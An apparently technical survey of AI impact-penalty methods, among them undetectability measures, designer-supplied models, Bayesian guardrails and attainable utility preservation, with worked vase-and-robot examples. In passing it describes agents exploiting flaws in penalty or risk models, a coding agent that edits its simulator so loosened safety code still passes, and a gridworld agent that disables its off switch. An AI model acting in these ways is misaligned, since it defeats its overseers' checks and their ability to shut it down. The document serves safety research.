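Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track a huge number of varied quantities goes by the name of "twenty billion questions". People choose the variables, and each possible world w then has a list of values V_w. Worlds with the same list count as the same. X is the event that the AI is turned on, and ¬X the event that it isn't. (To make ¬X possible, the start signal passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.) The penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any one list:

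R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

The variables must not depend too closely on whether the AI is on. Its own electricity use is unsuitable, but the electricity use of the whole county may be fine. The definitions can be rough. For example, the stock market's closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes down a certain wire. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates R itself. The designers therefore control what counts as a change but not the forecasts, so the AI is still not penalized for changes it doesn't foresee.

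The formula has a weakness that shows up with far fewer than a billion variables. Suppose there are 30 yes/no variables, which give about a billion possible lists. One records whether the vase is intact, and the other 29 are coin flips that the AI doesn't affect. The vase stays intact if the AI is off and breaks if it is on. Each list that can occur has a probability of 1 in 2²⁹, so R is only about two billionths, even though the AI is certain to break the vase. Comparing the probability of each variable separately would give a difference of 1. The original formula does give a large R when an AI steers the world into one particular configuration, because a single list then has a probability near 1. Armstrong and Levinstein were mainly concerned with that kind of AI, and they accept that softer versions of the formula could also work.

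Because people decide what counts, they can also exempt the effects they want. If the AI's job is to send a message O, the designers can compare worlds in which the same message went out, with the AI on or off:

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O) |

The AI can then send a useful message without a penalty for its contents. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message can still be very dangerous.

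### Frozen classifiers

Naiff and Goel suggest learning the measure of impact from people. A model that already understands its environment could learn how people rate the impact of various outcomes. Designers could train a separate classifier on these ratings so that the training doesn't change the agent's world model. Naiff and Goel compare this classifier to an existing one that detects injuries.

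One argument for a model supplied by the designers is that impact may be easier to learn than human values in general. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it has a large impact. Where people's ratings of impact differ, the designers can use the highest one. The classifier can also safely overrate impact, though this makes the agent less useful.

A classifier that rates outcomes still needs a prediction of them. If the agent supplies the prediction, the classifier will miss any outcomes the agent fails to foresee. If the classifier rates actions directly, it makes its own implicit prediction, which people can't easily inspect. Naiff and Goel also warn that the agent may learn to manipulate the check and exploit its errors, and call for studies of how often this happens.

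### Whatever the model omits is free

Suppose the robot can also cross the room through a side door, for a task reward of 0.95. It would leave the door open, and it predicts a 0.9 probability that the draught will break the vase. The designers' model covers collisions and vibration but not moving air, so it predicts no breakage on this route. The auxiliary goal is still worth 10 and λ is still 0.5.

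| Route | Task reward | Net reward, designers' model | Net reward, agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Side door | 0.95 | 0.95 | −3.55 |

With the designers' model, the robot goes through the side door and expects to break the vase. Without a penalty, it would take the shortcut, where even the designers put the risk at only 0.3, so the penalty makes things worse here. Any λ above about 0.017 moves the robot from the shortcut to the side door, and raising λ further doesn't move it away, because the designers' model predicts zero impact for the side door.

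In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, with limited resources forcing trade-offs among the attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

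Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their calculations, utility rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers include.

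Impact penalties are one remedy for attributes omitted from the robot's objective. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its objective is a real gain. But this requires a reference model that covers those attributes. An attribute missing from both the task reward and the reference model has no protection if sacrificing it frees something the robot can use.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. Their lower bound has the form

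bits needed ≥ (1/a) · D

D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The number a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If a is one in a million, the designers need a million times D, roughly because they need a long list of safe alternatives in case most turn out to be impossible to achieve. Designers can fix any single failure once they know about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

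The bound doesn't apply directly to a designer-supplied model. It assumes that the objective carries no information about the environment beyond what follows from people's preferences, whereas a simulator consists of such information. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes, or clusters of similar outcomes, are independent. But the danger still comes from competence. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and a robot that knew nothing about draughts would have no reliable way to exploit a model that omits them.

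A model supplied by the designers is independent of the agent only if the agent cannot change it. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its objective is to reduce outages with code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes.

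### A model that goes out of date

A model that was complete when people approved it can become incomplete later. Suppose someone moves the vase from the shortcut to the detour. The frozen model still gives the shortcut a net reward of −0.5 and the detour 0.8, so the robot takes the detour even if it can see the vase there. The agent's own model could at least take account of what the robot sees.

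Sometimes the agent's presence changes the world its model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, which would undermine safety estimates based on earlier traffic. They also note that if a model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The error rate ε rises as the world changes and the model becomes less accurate.

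Learned models also become outdated. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents notice changes in their environment. The agents gave the same assessment before and after a change in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, with rates of 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. They also tended to settle early on models that were mostly correct but incomplete, so they could miss changes in the factors they had overlooked. An agent that can learn about the moved vase may therefore still fail to do so, which reduces the advantage of its own model over a frozen one.

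### Wider lists, more caution and human updates

One reply to the omission problem is to monitor many overlapping variables. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. They also argue that each added variable makes a loophole harder to find, because the AI must satisfy every constraint at once. The variables need not matter in themselves. Naiff and Goel observe that the moon's disappearance would count as a high impact even to someone who cared only about its knock-on effects.

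In the vase example, the designers could add the room's temperature and the sound of a crash to their list of variables. This works if the agent makes the forecasts, since the agent predicts that the open door will cool the room and probably cause a crash. It doesn't help if the designers' simulator makes them, because a simulator that leaves out moving air predicts the same temperature and no crash on every route. Redundant variables can therefore make up for a variable the designers forgot, but not for a mechanism missing from their simulator. They also protect better against large disruptions than against small local harms, which affect fewer variables.

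A second reply is to be cautious about whatever lies outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. For people, whose behavior is hard to predict, a model can list possible behaviors without giving them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under every one. In the side door example, this could mean assuming the worst-case penalty of 10. The net reward would be 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and the robot would take the detour.

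It is hard to know when to be cautious. A simulator that doesn't model air can't flag the side door as unusual. Designers could treat every untested route as outside the model, which would stop the robot here but would also rule out most new solutions, including harmless ones. The monitoring that Ammann describes could catch the gap after the first accident, because a broken vase that the model didn't predict is an anomaly. That is soon enough for vases, but too late for harms that must not happen even once.

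Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems can exist, so can sufficiently accurate world models. The inference is reasonable, but the accurate model might exist only inside the agent, and people might not be able to build an equally good one or audit it in time.

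The last reply is to let only people update the model. Some researchers have designed ways to collect the missing information. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the system asks a human overseer which features it may change, choosing the most informative questions. The system can ask only about features it already represents. In another method, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, the system learns a separate penalty for side effects and reduces them while staying close to the best policy for its task.

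Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when regular updates to a robot's objective are enough. At fixed intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. If the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute omitted from its objective for a tiny gain, switching it off at once gives the best guaranteed result. Updates work better if the robot never wastes resources. The person then puts the attributes that currently matter most into the objective, and each small step improves the state of the world as long as the robot moves slowly enough. If the robot also holds the omitted attributes constant between updates, and the person picks which attributes it may trade off, the process converges on the best possible state.

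These results assume that the person knows every attribute and can say how much each one matters. They cover attributes that people left out for lack of room, but not ones that nobody thought of, such as draughts. They also assume that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, whereas the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

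## The case for an idealized predictor

An agent is not penalized for harm it fails to foresee if the penalty comes from its own model, or for effects the designers left out if the penalty comes from a model they supplied. An idealized predictor depends only on a stated body of evidence, not on the agent's or the designers' reasoning.

### Harm that the evidence reveals

In the vase example, the robot had not learned what vibration does to a shelf, and its designers left moving air out of their simulator. Physics textbooks cover both. A predictor whose evidence includes those textbooks and a plan of the room would identify the risk on the shortcut and at the side door, so neither oversight would lower the penalty.

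This standard also leaves the agent nothing to exploit. If the idealized predictor has all of the agent's evidence and reasons at least as well, it will draw any sound conclusion the agent can.

An idealized predictor also allows an agent's estimate of its impact to be wrong. Under Nayebi's Belief-AUP, if an assistant has just cut the power but is sure the power supply is intact, its correct penalty is zero. With the idealized predictor, that zero is an error if the assistant's own observations pointed to a cut cable.

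The idealized estimate isn't always the most cautious one, since good evidence can also show that a risk is smaller than the designers fear.

### The undetectability measure

Armstrong and Levinstein build an idealized predictor into one of their penalties. They imagine a resident of nineteenth-century London who left no record of any kind. If nobody today can tell from all the surviving evidence whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact. A low-impact AI should be similarly hard to detect. The measure works as follows:

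1. The AI has a probability estimator P′, which is bounded because any real machine has limited time and memory.
2. P is the unbounded equivalent of P′. The AI can't run P, but it can use P′ to estimate what P would conclude, much as a person can guess the answer to a long sum without working it out.
3. The background information b covers the world before the AI starts. As before, X is the event that the AI is on and ¬X the event that it is off.
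4. The AI considers events g in one slice of the future, such as the state of the world in 50 years.
5. For each event, it estimates how far P's prediction with the AI on differs from P's prediction with the AI off.
6. It averages the size of this difference over its uncertainty about P and over the events it expects.

R = E′( | P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) | )

E′ is an average that the AI calculates with P′. If R is zero, the AI expects that even the unbounded predictor would forecast the same future whether the AI is on or off.

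Suppose a robot is about to turn a valve. Diagrams on file show whether this will fill a tank or drain it, but the robot hasn't worked through them and thinks the two are equally likely. If the robot does nothing, the tank has a 0.5 chance of being full tomorrow. If it turns the valve, P would put the chance at either 0.9 or 0.1. The robot's own estimate stays at 0.5, so comparing its own estimates shows no impact. But P's estimate moves by 0.4 in either case, so R is 0.4. If no diagrams existed and nothing else in the evidence settled the matter, P would also stay at 0.5 and R would be zero.

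The measure therefore penalizes a gamble when more thought would reveal the outcome. Turner's version of AUP doesn't penalize such a gamble if the gains and losses balance. The measure must take the absolute value of each possible change before averaging to penalize the gamble. Naiff and Goel restate the measure without the absolute value, so the two possible changes of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel.

Armstrong and Levinstein see a difficulty with this version. With access to the whole slice of the future, P might always detect the AI, however little it did. They therefore also ask how much data P would need. P receives a random proportion ρ of the data in the slice, written g^ρ, and compares how probable the data are with the AI on and off:

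R = the smallest ρ at which E′[ P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b) ], or the same average with the ratio inverted, exceeds 10

The threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the slice holds 1,000 independent records. If an AI has reorganized the world, each record might be twice as probable with the AI on as with it off. Four records then give a ratio of 16, so R is 0.004. If the AI has had less effect, each record might be only 1.01 times as probable. The ratio then passes 10 after 232 records, so R is 0.232. If the factor is 1.002, the ratio never passes 10, because all 1,000 records together give only about 7.4.

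As printed, this R is larger for the quieter AI, so subtracting it from the reward would penalize the wrong AI. A designer could use 1 − R instead and set the penalty to zero if P never passes 10.

Ratios have an advantage over the "twenty billion questions" formula, where 29 irrelevant coin flips hid a broken vase. The flips have the same probabilities whether the AI is on or off, so they cancel out of the ratio.

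How easy an AI is to detect is only a rough guide to how much its effects matter. A harmless AI that becomes famous leaves many records. Armstrong and Levinstein partly deal with this by sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active. Any visible impact then comes from its decisions, not its existence. The opposite error is harder to fix, because some harms leave few traces. If a robot breaks a vase and someone sweeps up the pieces, there may be nothing to find in 50 years.

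### Chaotic effects

A predictor that could trace the chaotic effects of actions as small as lifting a finger would assign a large impact to every action, and the agent would do nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that agents become more inclined toward inaction as they get better at predicting detailed consequences, for example with a powerful physics engine. Agents need good predictions to avoid side effects, so Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making them worse at prediction. Designers could instead limit the predictor's evidence, time horizon, or level of detail.

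Limiting the predictor's evidence works best, because a predictor with unlimited computation can still lack knowledge. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever a certain long number is even, and the agent's action adds one to the number. A predictor that knows the last digit can tell whether the action will switch the lamp on or off, so the action changes its probability that the lamp is lit by 1. Without the digit, a predictor gives a probability of 0.5 with or without the action, however fast it computes. Similarly, nobody has measured the atmosphere precisely enough to say which storms a lifted finger will cause or prevent.

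Lindner and colleagues suggest a penalty along these lines that would compare the probability of each future state under the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, averaging over all external disturbances. In 2021 they knew of no method that had implemented the idea.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge from computation in its design for an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. P* is the true probability distribution, which nobody knows. Pₙ is the posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of starting assumptions on n observations. Pₙ can be wrong, but it represents what one can reasonably anticipate from the available information, so a penalty on foreseeable impact needs Pₙ rather than P*.

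Someone still has to choose the predictor's evidence. If it includes only what a careless agent noticed, the predictor will miss avoidable harms, but if it includes the position of every air molecule, the chaos problem returns.

Limiting how far ahead the predictor looks is less useful. A limit would exclude the shift in the planets' orbits over a billion years. But lifting a finger could delay a conception within weeks, so a prediction of the world 50 years ahead would still include chaotic effects. A limit of a few days would exclude most of these effects, but it would also exclude the harm from a poison that takes years to act.

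Leaving out detail helps with the positions of atoms, but Lindner and colleagues point out that chaos also affects coarse features such as the weather. Tiny disturbances can change whether it rains in Dhaka on a given day ten years from now.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest counting an AI's impact as high if knowing that the AI is on tells you much more about the future than knowing some generic fact does. To a predictor that traces chaotic effects, almost every fact matters a great deal, so a careful AI wouldn't stand out, but one that had taken over the world would. The result depends on which facts the designers use for comparison.

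### A predictor nobody can run

The other objection is that no computer can run P, so the AI has to fall back on its own estimator, P′.

The two standards still differ, but less than one might hope. Suppose P′ is unbiased about P, so that the agent's estimate for any event equals the average of the estimates it thinks P might give. This is a reasonable assumption, because an agent that expected a better reasoner to give a higher number would raise its own. Then:

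E′( | P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) | ) ≥ | P′(g | X, b) − P′(g | ¬X, b) |

The left side is the agent's estimate of its impact by the idealized standard, and the right side is its impact according to its own model. The inequality holds because opposite changes can cancel if we average them before taking the size, but not if we average their sizes.

The two sides differ only if the agent is unsure of the direction of an effect, as with the valve. Crossing the room can't make the vase safer, so the robot knows the direction of that effect. If its own estimate of breakage is 0.02, its average guess about P's estimate is also 0.02, and it takes the shortcut, even though P's estimate would be 0.4. When an action can only increase the risk of harm, an agent that estimates the idealized penalty with an unbiased P′ is no more careful than one that uses its own model directly.

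The idealized predictor is still useful as a target for training. Bengio and colleagues propose a separate predictor, Q, that learns to approximate Pₙ. More computation brings Q closer to Pₙ, while more data changes Pₙ itself. They design the training never to reward Q for the real-world effects of its predictions, since such rewards could teach Q to steer events.

A guardrail then uses Q to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the risk of a specified harm. It measures the increase in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Raising the chance of harm from 0.01% to 1% adds about 4.6 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. The guardrail is therefore much more sensitive to new risks than to small changes in existing ones. Like an inaction baseline,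 it assumes that withholding an answer is safe.

The paper's safety theorem addresses hidden goals but doesn't cover honest errors caused by too little data or computation. It also leaves open whether the evidence is good enough for Pₙ to recognize the relevant hazards. Once trained and deployed, Q is in effect a designer-supplied model with a better target, and an agent could exploit its errors. Current predictors also have practical limits. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

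### Averages and worst cases

One can approximate an idealized predictor by using several world models at once. Each model starts with a prior weight, and the evidence shifts weight toward the models that predicted it best. The agent can then act on the weighted average of all the models' predictions or on the worst prediction among the plausible models.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the models to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee always accepts the highest estimate of harm, it never underestimates the true risk.

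Suppose three models of the vase's shelf fit the robot's evidence. The shelf is firm in the first (weight 0.95), shaky in the second (0.04) and loose in the third (0.01). The chance that the shortcut breaks the vase is 0.005 if the shelf is firm, 0.4 if it is shaky and 0.9 if it is loose. The detour is still worth 0.8.

| Rule | Chance of breakage used | Net reward of shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
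| Weighted average | 0.03 | 0.85 | Shortcut |
| Worst of firm and shaky | 0.4 | −1 | Detour |
| Worst of all three | 0.9 | −3.5 | Detour |

The simplest bound in the paper uses the model with the largest product of weight and harm probability. Here that is the shaky-shelf model, whose product is 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016. With enough independent observations from the same source, the true chance of harm is no higher than this model's harm probability. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

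Another bound drops the requirement of independence, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models above it. With α at 0.03, it keeps the firm and shaky shelves. With α at 0.004, it keeps all three. The guarantee is:

if α < δ × (prior weight of the true model), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept models is never below the true chance of harm

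If the true model's prior weight is 0.1 and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005. The robot would then have to consider the loose shelf. If the prior weight is one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and some of the kept models may predict great danger from harmless actions. Both bounds hold only if the true model is among the candidates.

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent had up to 25 turns to infer which of 1,024 hidden patterns determined the rewards. If a reward went above a set threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. A guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated risk of an explosion was above a limit.

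The worst-case rule with a small α rejected almost every arm, which led to few explosions but little reward. With a moderate α, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guardrail given the true pattern had almost no explosions when the risk limit was low, but many when it was 10% per turn, since a 10% risk on each of 25 turns amounts to a 93% chance of at least one. These results give no clear reason to prefer the worst case to the average, even when the true pattern is always among the candidates.

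The rules also limit the chance of a specified harm instead of penalizing change. To turn the worst-case rule into an impact penalty, designers could use each plausible model to compare acting with doing nothing, then take the largest difference as the penalty. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in a learned risk estimator, a danger with any separate penalty model.

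### Pessimism about unprecedented events

A worst-case rule can also protect against harms that nobody has specified. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its world models by weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead. It is most likely to defer when it thinks the mentor could earn much more reward, and it always defers when its own worst-case value is zero.

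The safety proof relies on a gloomy model for each possible event E. This model is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. No evidence can count against the gloomy model relative to the true one before E happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore probably keeps the gloomy model, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If w is the gloomy model's prior weight, then:

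chance that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

If w is 0.001, the designers need a β of 0.99999 to make this chance at least 99%. They don't have to describe E or even recognize it when it happens. But the true model must be among the candidates, the agent's models must be complex enough to detect E, and the real rewards must never fall to zero. The designers also have to trust the mentor not to cause E.

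Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the full agent is far too demanding to compute.

This agent avoids much more than foreseeable harm. It avoids causing new events even when no evidence suggests they are bad, so the mentor may also have to introduce harmless innovations. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

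### Reasonable foreseeability in law

Courts also need a standard that is stricter than what a person actually foresaw but doesn't require perfect foresight. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how US negligence law should treat personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents. To decide whether a defendant was careless, a jury usually asks what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. It considers how likely and how severe the harm was, and what precautions the defendant could have taken. It takes into account what the defendant knew at the time or would have known with reasonable care, but not facts that emerged later.

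The law also doesn't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact injury for a jury to find carelessness. In an example that Abungu takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two equally drunk people drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent because they created the same risks. However, a defendant may not be liable if the harm was too remote. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railroad guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured a bystander some distance away. The court held that the railroad owed her no duty of care, because the harm to her was not reasonably predictable. A predictor with information about the package's contents might have predicted that harm.

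AI developers may argue that nobody could have foreseen how a complex system would fail. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee asks whether a reasonable person can foresee what a system will do if its own builders can't. Abungu replies that developers choose to build opaque and autonomous systems, often because they put performance ahead of interpretability. He argues that when courts decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, they should accept that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still decide from the facts of each case whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

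This standard applies to developers, not to the AI agent. Courts can also gather evidence after an accident, while an impact penalty must be computed before the agent acts. Still, "knew or should have known" suggests a practical rule of using the higher of the agent's own estimate and a competent outside model's estimate.

In the vase example, the agent estimates the chance of breakage at 0.02 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the side door, while the designers estimate 0.3 and 0. Using the higher estimate for each route gives the shortcut a net reward of −0.5 and the side door −3.55, so the agent takes the detour. With either model alone, it would have taken one of the riskier routes. The combined rule still misses any effect that neither model predicts, and it can block a safe action if either model overestimates the risk.

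## How attainable utility preservation depends on learned values

A reference model has to produce numbers that a penalty can use. For attainable utility preservation (AUP), these are Q-values for a set of auxiliary goals. The 2018 version calculates them from an explicit model of future observations, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the 2019 version, the agent learns the Q-values by trial and error. This agent has no model that predicts the next state, so its learned Q-values serve as the reference model.

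### The 2019 penalty

Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as a sum over the auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

Here Qᵢ is the Q-value for goal i, and the no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. The agent's total reward is then

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, the agent could earn 100 for the first and 60 for the second. After pushing a box into a corner, it could earn 98 and 0. The penalty is 2 + 60 = 62, and dividing it by the scale, 100 + 60 = 160, gives a ratio of about 0.39.

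The scale gives λ a plain meaning. An agent that shuts down can earn nothing more for any goal, so the penalty for shutting down equals the scale and the ratio is 1. λ is therefore the price of losing every ability at once. In the main experiments it was about 0.67, and finishing a level earned a reward of 1. (The paper expresses this as a budget of 150 "impact units", each one-hundredth of the scale.)

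### Learning the values and the policy together

The agent keeps a table of Q-values for each auxiliary goal and another for the penalized task. Suppose it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. It then updates every table with the same rule, known as Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the given goal's reward for this step, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. One step of experience can update all the tables, because the agent only needs to know which state it reached and what the reward for the step is under each goal.

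For the penalized task, r is the task reward minus the penalty, which the agent calculates from the current auxiliary tables. This means r changes while the agent is learning to maximize it.

If every table starts at zero, the first penalties are zero, so the agent isn't penalized for the first vase it breaks. Acting and doing nothing have the same value for every goal, so their difference is zero whatever the action does. The scale is also zero, and in that case Turner and colleagues don't divide by it.

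The next penalties can be much too high. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, α is 1 and λ is 0.67. The agent pushes a box, which earns 0.7 for the goal, so the table now has 0.7 for pushing and 0 for the untried no-op. The divisor is still zero, so the penalty for pushing again from the same state would be 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.47. The agent then tries the no-op, which earns 0.01. The ratio rises to 0.69 / 0.01 = 69, and the penalty for pushing rises to about 46. After long experience, the values might settle at 200 for pushing and 199 for doing nothing, which would make the penalty for pushing about 0.003.

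The push has the same effect on the box throughout. The early penalties depend mostly on which actions the agent has tried, and dividing by a scale near zero magnifies the difference. Until the scale reflects what the agent could really achieve, the ratio doesn't measure a share of its abilities.

The separate tables also weaken the argument that an agent with one model has no gap to exploit. The task table may assign a shortcut a high value before the auxiliary tables reflect what the shortcut destroys.

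### How errors in the values affect the penalty

Suppose every learned Q-value is within e of its limit, the value it would reach after unlimited learning. For one goal, let A and B be the learned values of acting and of doing nothing, and let A\* and B\* be their limits. Then:

| |A − B| − |A\* − B\*| | ≤ |A − A\*| + |B − B\*| ≤ 2e

The first step holds because moving two numbers can't change the gap between them by more than the two movements combined. Adding up n goals gives

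| learned penalty − limiting penalty | ≤ 2ne

With 30 goals and an e of 0.01, the unscaled penalty is within 0.6 of its limit.

The effect of an error of 0.6 in the penalty depends on the scale. In the gridworld experiments, auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.996, so a Q-value can reach 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. If the values average 125, the scale for 30 goals is 3,750, and the error changes the agent's reward by only about 0.0001.

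The bound is a worst case. If the agent overrates acting and doing nothing by the same amount, the two errors cancel. But an undiscovered harm affects only one of the two estimates. An agent that doesn't know a push will break the vase overrates pushing but may value doing nothing correctly, in which case its penalty is too low by the full value of the vase.

Random errors in the learned values can make an agent penalize harmless actions. If an action changes nothing, its value for each goal should equal the value of doing nothing, and the penalty should be zero. But the formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so any errors that don't cancel make the penalty positive. Averaging over more goals doesn't remove this excess. An agent with poorly learned values can therefore overlook harms it hasn't discovered and still be too cautious about other actions.

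Turner and colleagues also bound the error in the ratio. Suppose the penalty and the scale are each within ε of their limits. Let C be the smallest limiting scale in any state, and let B now stand for the largest sum of the limiting penalty and scale. If ε is smaller than C, then:

error in the agent's reward ≤ λ · εB / ( C · (C − ε) )

With λ at 0.67, C at 10 and B at 20, an ε of 1 allows an error of about 0.15. An ε of 9 allows an error of 12, or 12 times the reward for finishing a level. The bound becomes useless as ε approaches the smallest scale, which happens when an agent has only begun to learn.

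### The convergence theorem

The same paper proves that the penalty, the penalized reward and the Q-values for the penalized task all converge with probability 1. The theorem has these conditions:

- The numbers of states, actions and auxiliary goals are finite, and γ is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state without limit, while gradually shifting toward the actions it rates best.
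- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is an example.
- The scale converges to a positive number in every state.

The proof first uses a standard result to show that the auxiliary Q-values converge. It then uses the 2ne bound to extend this to the penalty, and the bound on the ratio to extend it to the reward. The last step, showing that the final Q-values converge, needs a very accurate reward, because a persistent error in the reward can grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ) in the Q-values, which is 250 when γ is 0.996. To get the final Q-values within 0.1 of their limits, the reward must first be within 0.0002 of its limit.

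The theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes or how much damage the agent does in the meantime. Its exploration condition requires the agent to try harmful actions again and again. The agent can do this in a simulation that resets after each episode, but in a real room it can't return to the state with an intact vase after breaking it, so it can't gather the experience the theorem assumes.

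The convergence guarantee also assumes that the world's rules stay fixed. Suppose the agent uses the learning rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and has tried an action 1,000 times when someone moves the vase to a shakier shelf. Each new try moves the estimate less than 0.1% of the way toward the new result, and after another 1,000 tries the old experience still has about half the weight. A constant learning rate would adapt faster, but it would violate the condition that the squares of the rates have a finite sum.

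Even full convergence doesn't protect the vase if none of the auxiliary goals depends on it.

### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in small gridworlds with episodes of at most 20 steps. In three levels, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing dog, or disabling its off switch. The other two levels used the sushi to test for interference and the vase on the belt to test for offsetting.

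The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. During the first 4,000 episodes, it chose a random action 80% of the time, mainly to learn the auxiliary values. During the last 2,000, it chose a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action it rated best. The researchers averaged the results over 50 trials. They scored 1 for completing the objective and subtracted 2 for a side effect, a deduction the agent did not observe.

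The experiments used a constant learning rate of 1, which doesn't meet the theorem's condition. This is harmless in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so there is no noise to average out. In a world with chance events, each new outcome would overwrite what the agent had learned from earlier outcomes of the same action in the same state.

The study also included agents that planned nine steps ahead with the simulator itself, so they predicted the next states perfectly. But the AUP planners took their auxiliary Q-values from the model-free agent, which learned without a simulator, so they still relied on learned estimates of what each outcome was worth.

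| Agent | Box and dog | Off switch | Vase on belt | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Planning, starting-state baseline | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Planning, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Planning, losses only | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

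These results show that random goals can be enough to protect a box or a dog that the designers never mentioned, but the test conditions are favorable. The levels have few states, the agent can practise each one thousands of times, and each level tests for a single side effect.

### Why the model-free agent disables its off switch

In the off-switch level, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. The penalty should discourage disabling the switch, since it counts gains in ability. But the model-free agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting just one step. The Q-value for waiting is based on pursuing the auxiliary goal optimally after that step, which includes disabling the switch on the second step.

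Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, over 20 steps with no discounting. The agent can collect 20 whether it disables the switch immediately or waits a step first. The difference is zero, so disabling the switch incurs no penalty. More training wouldn't help, because both values are already correct.

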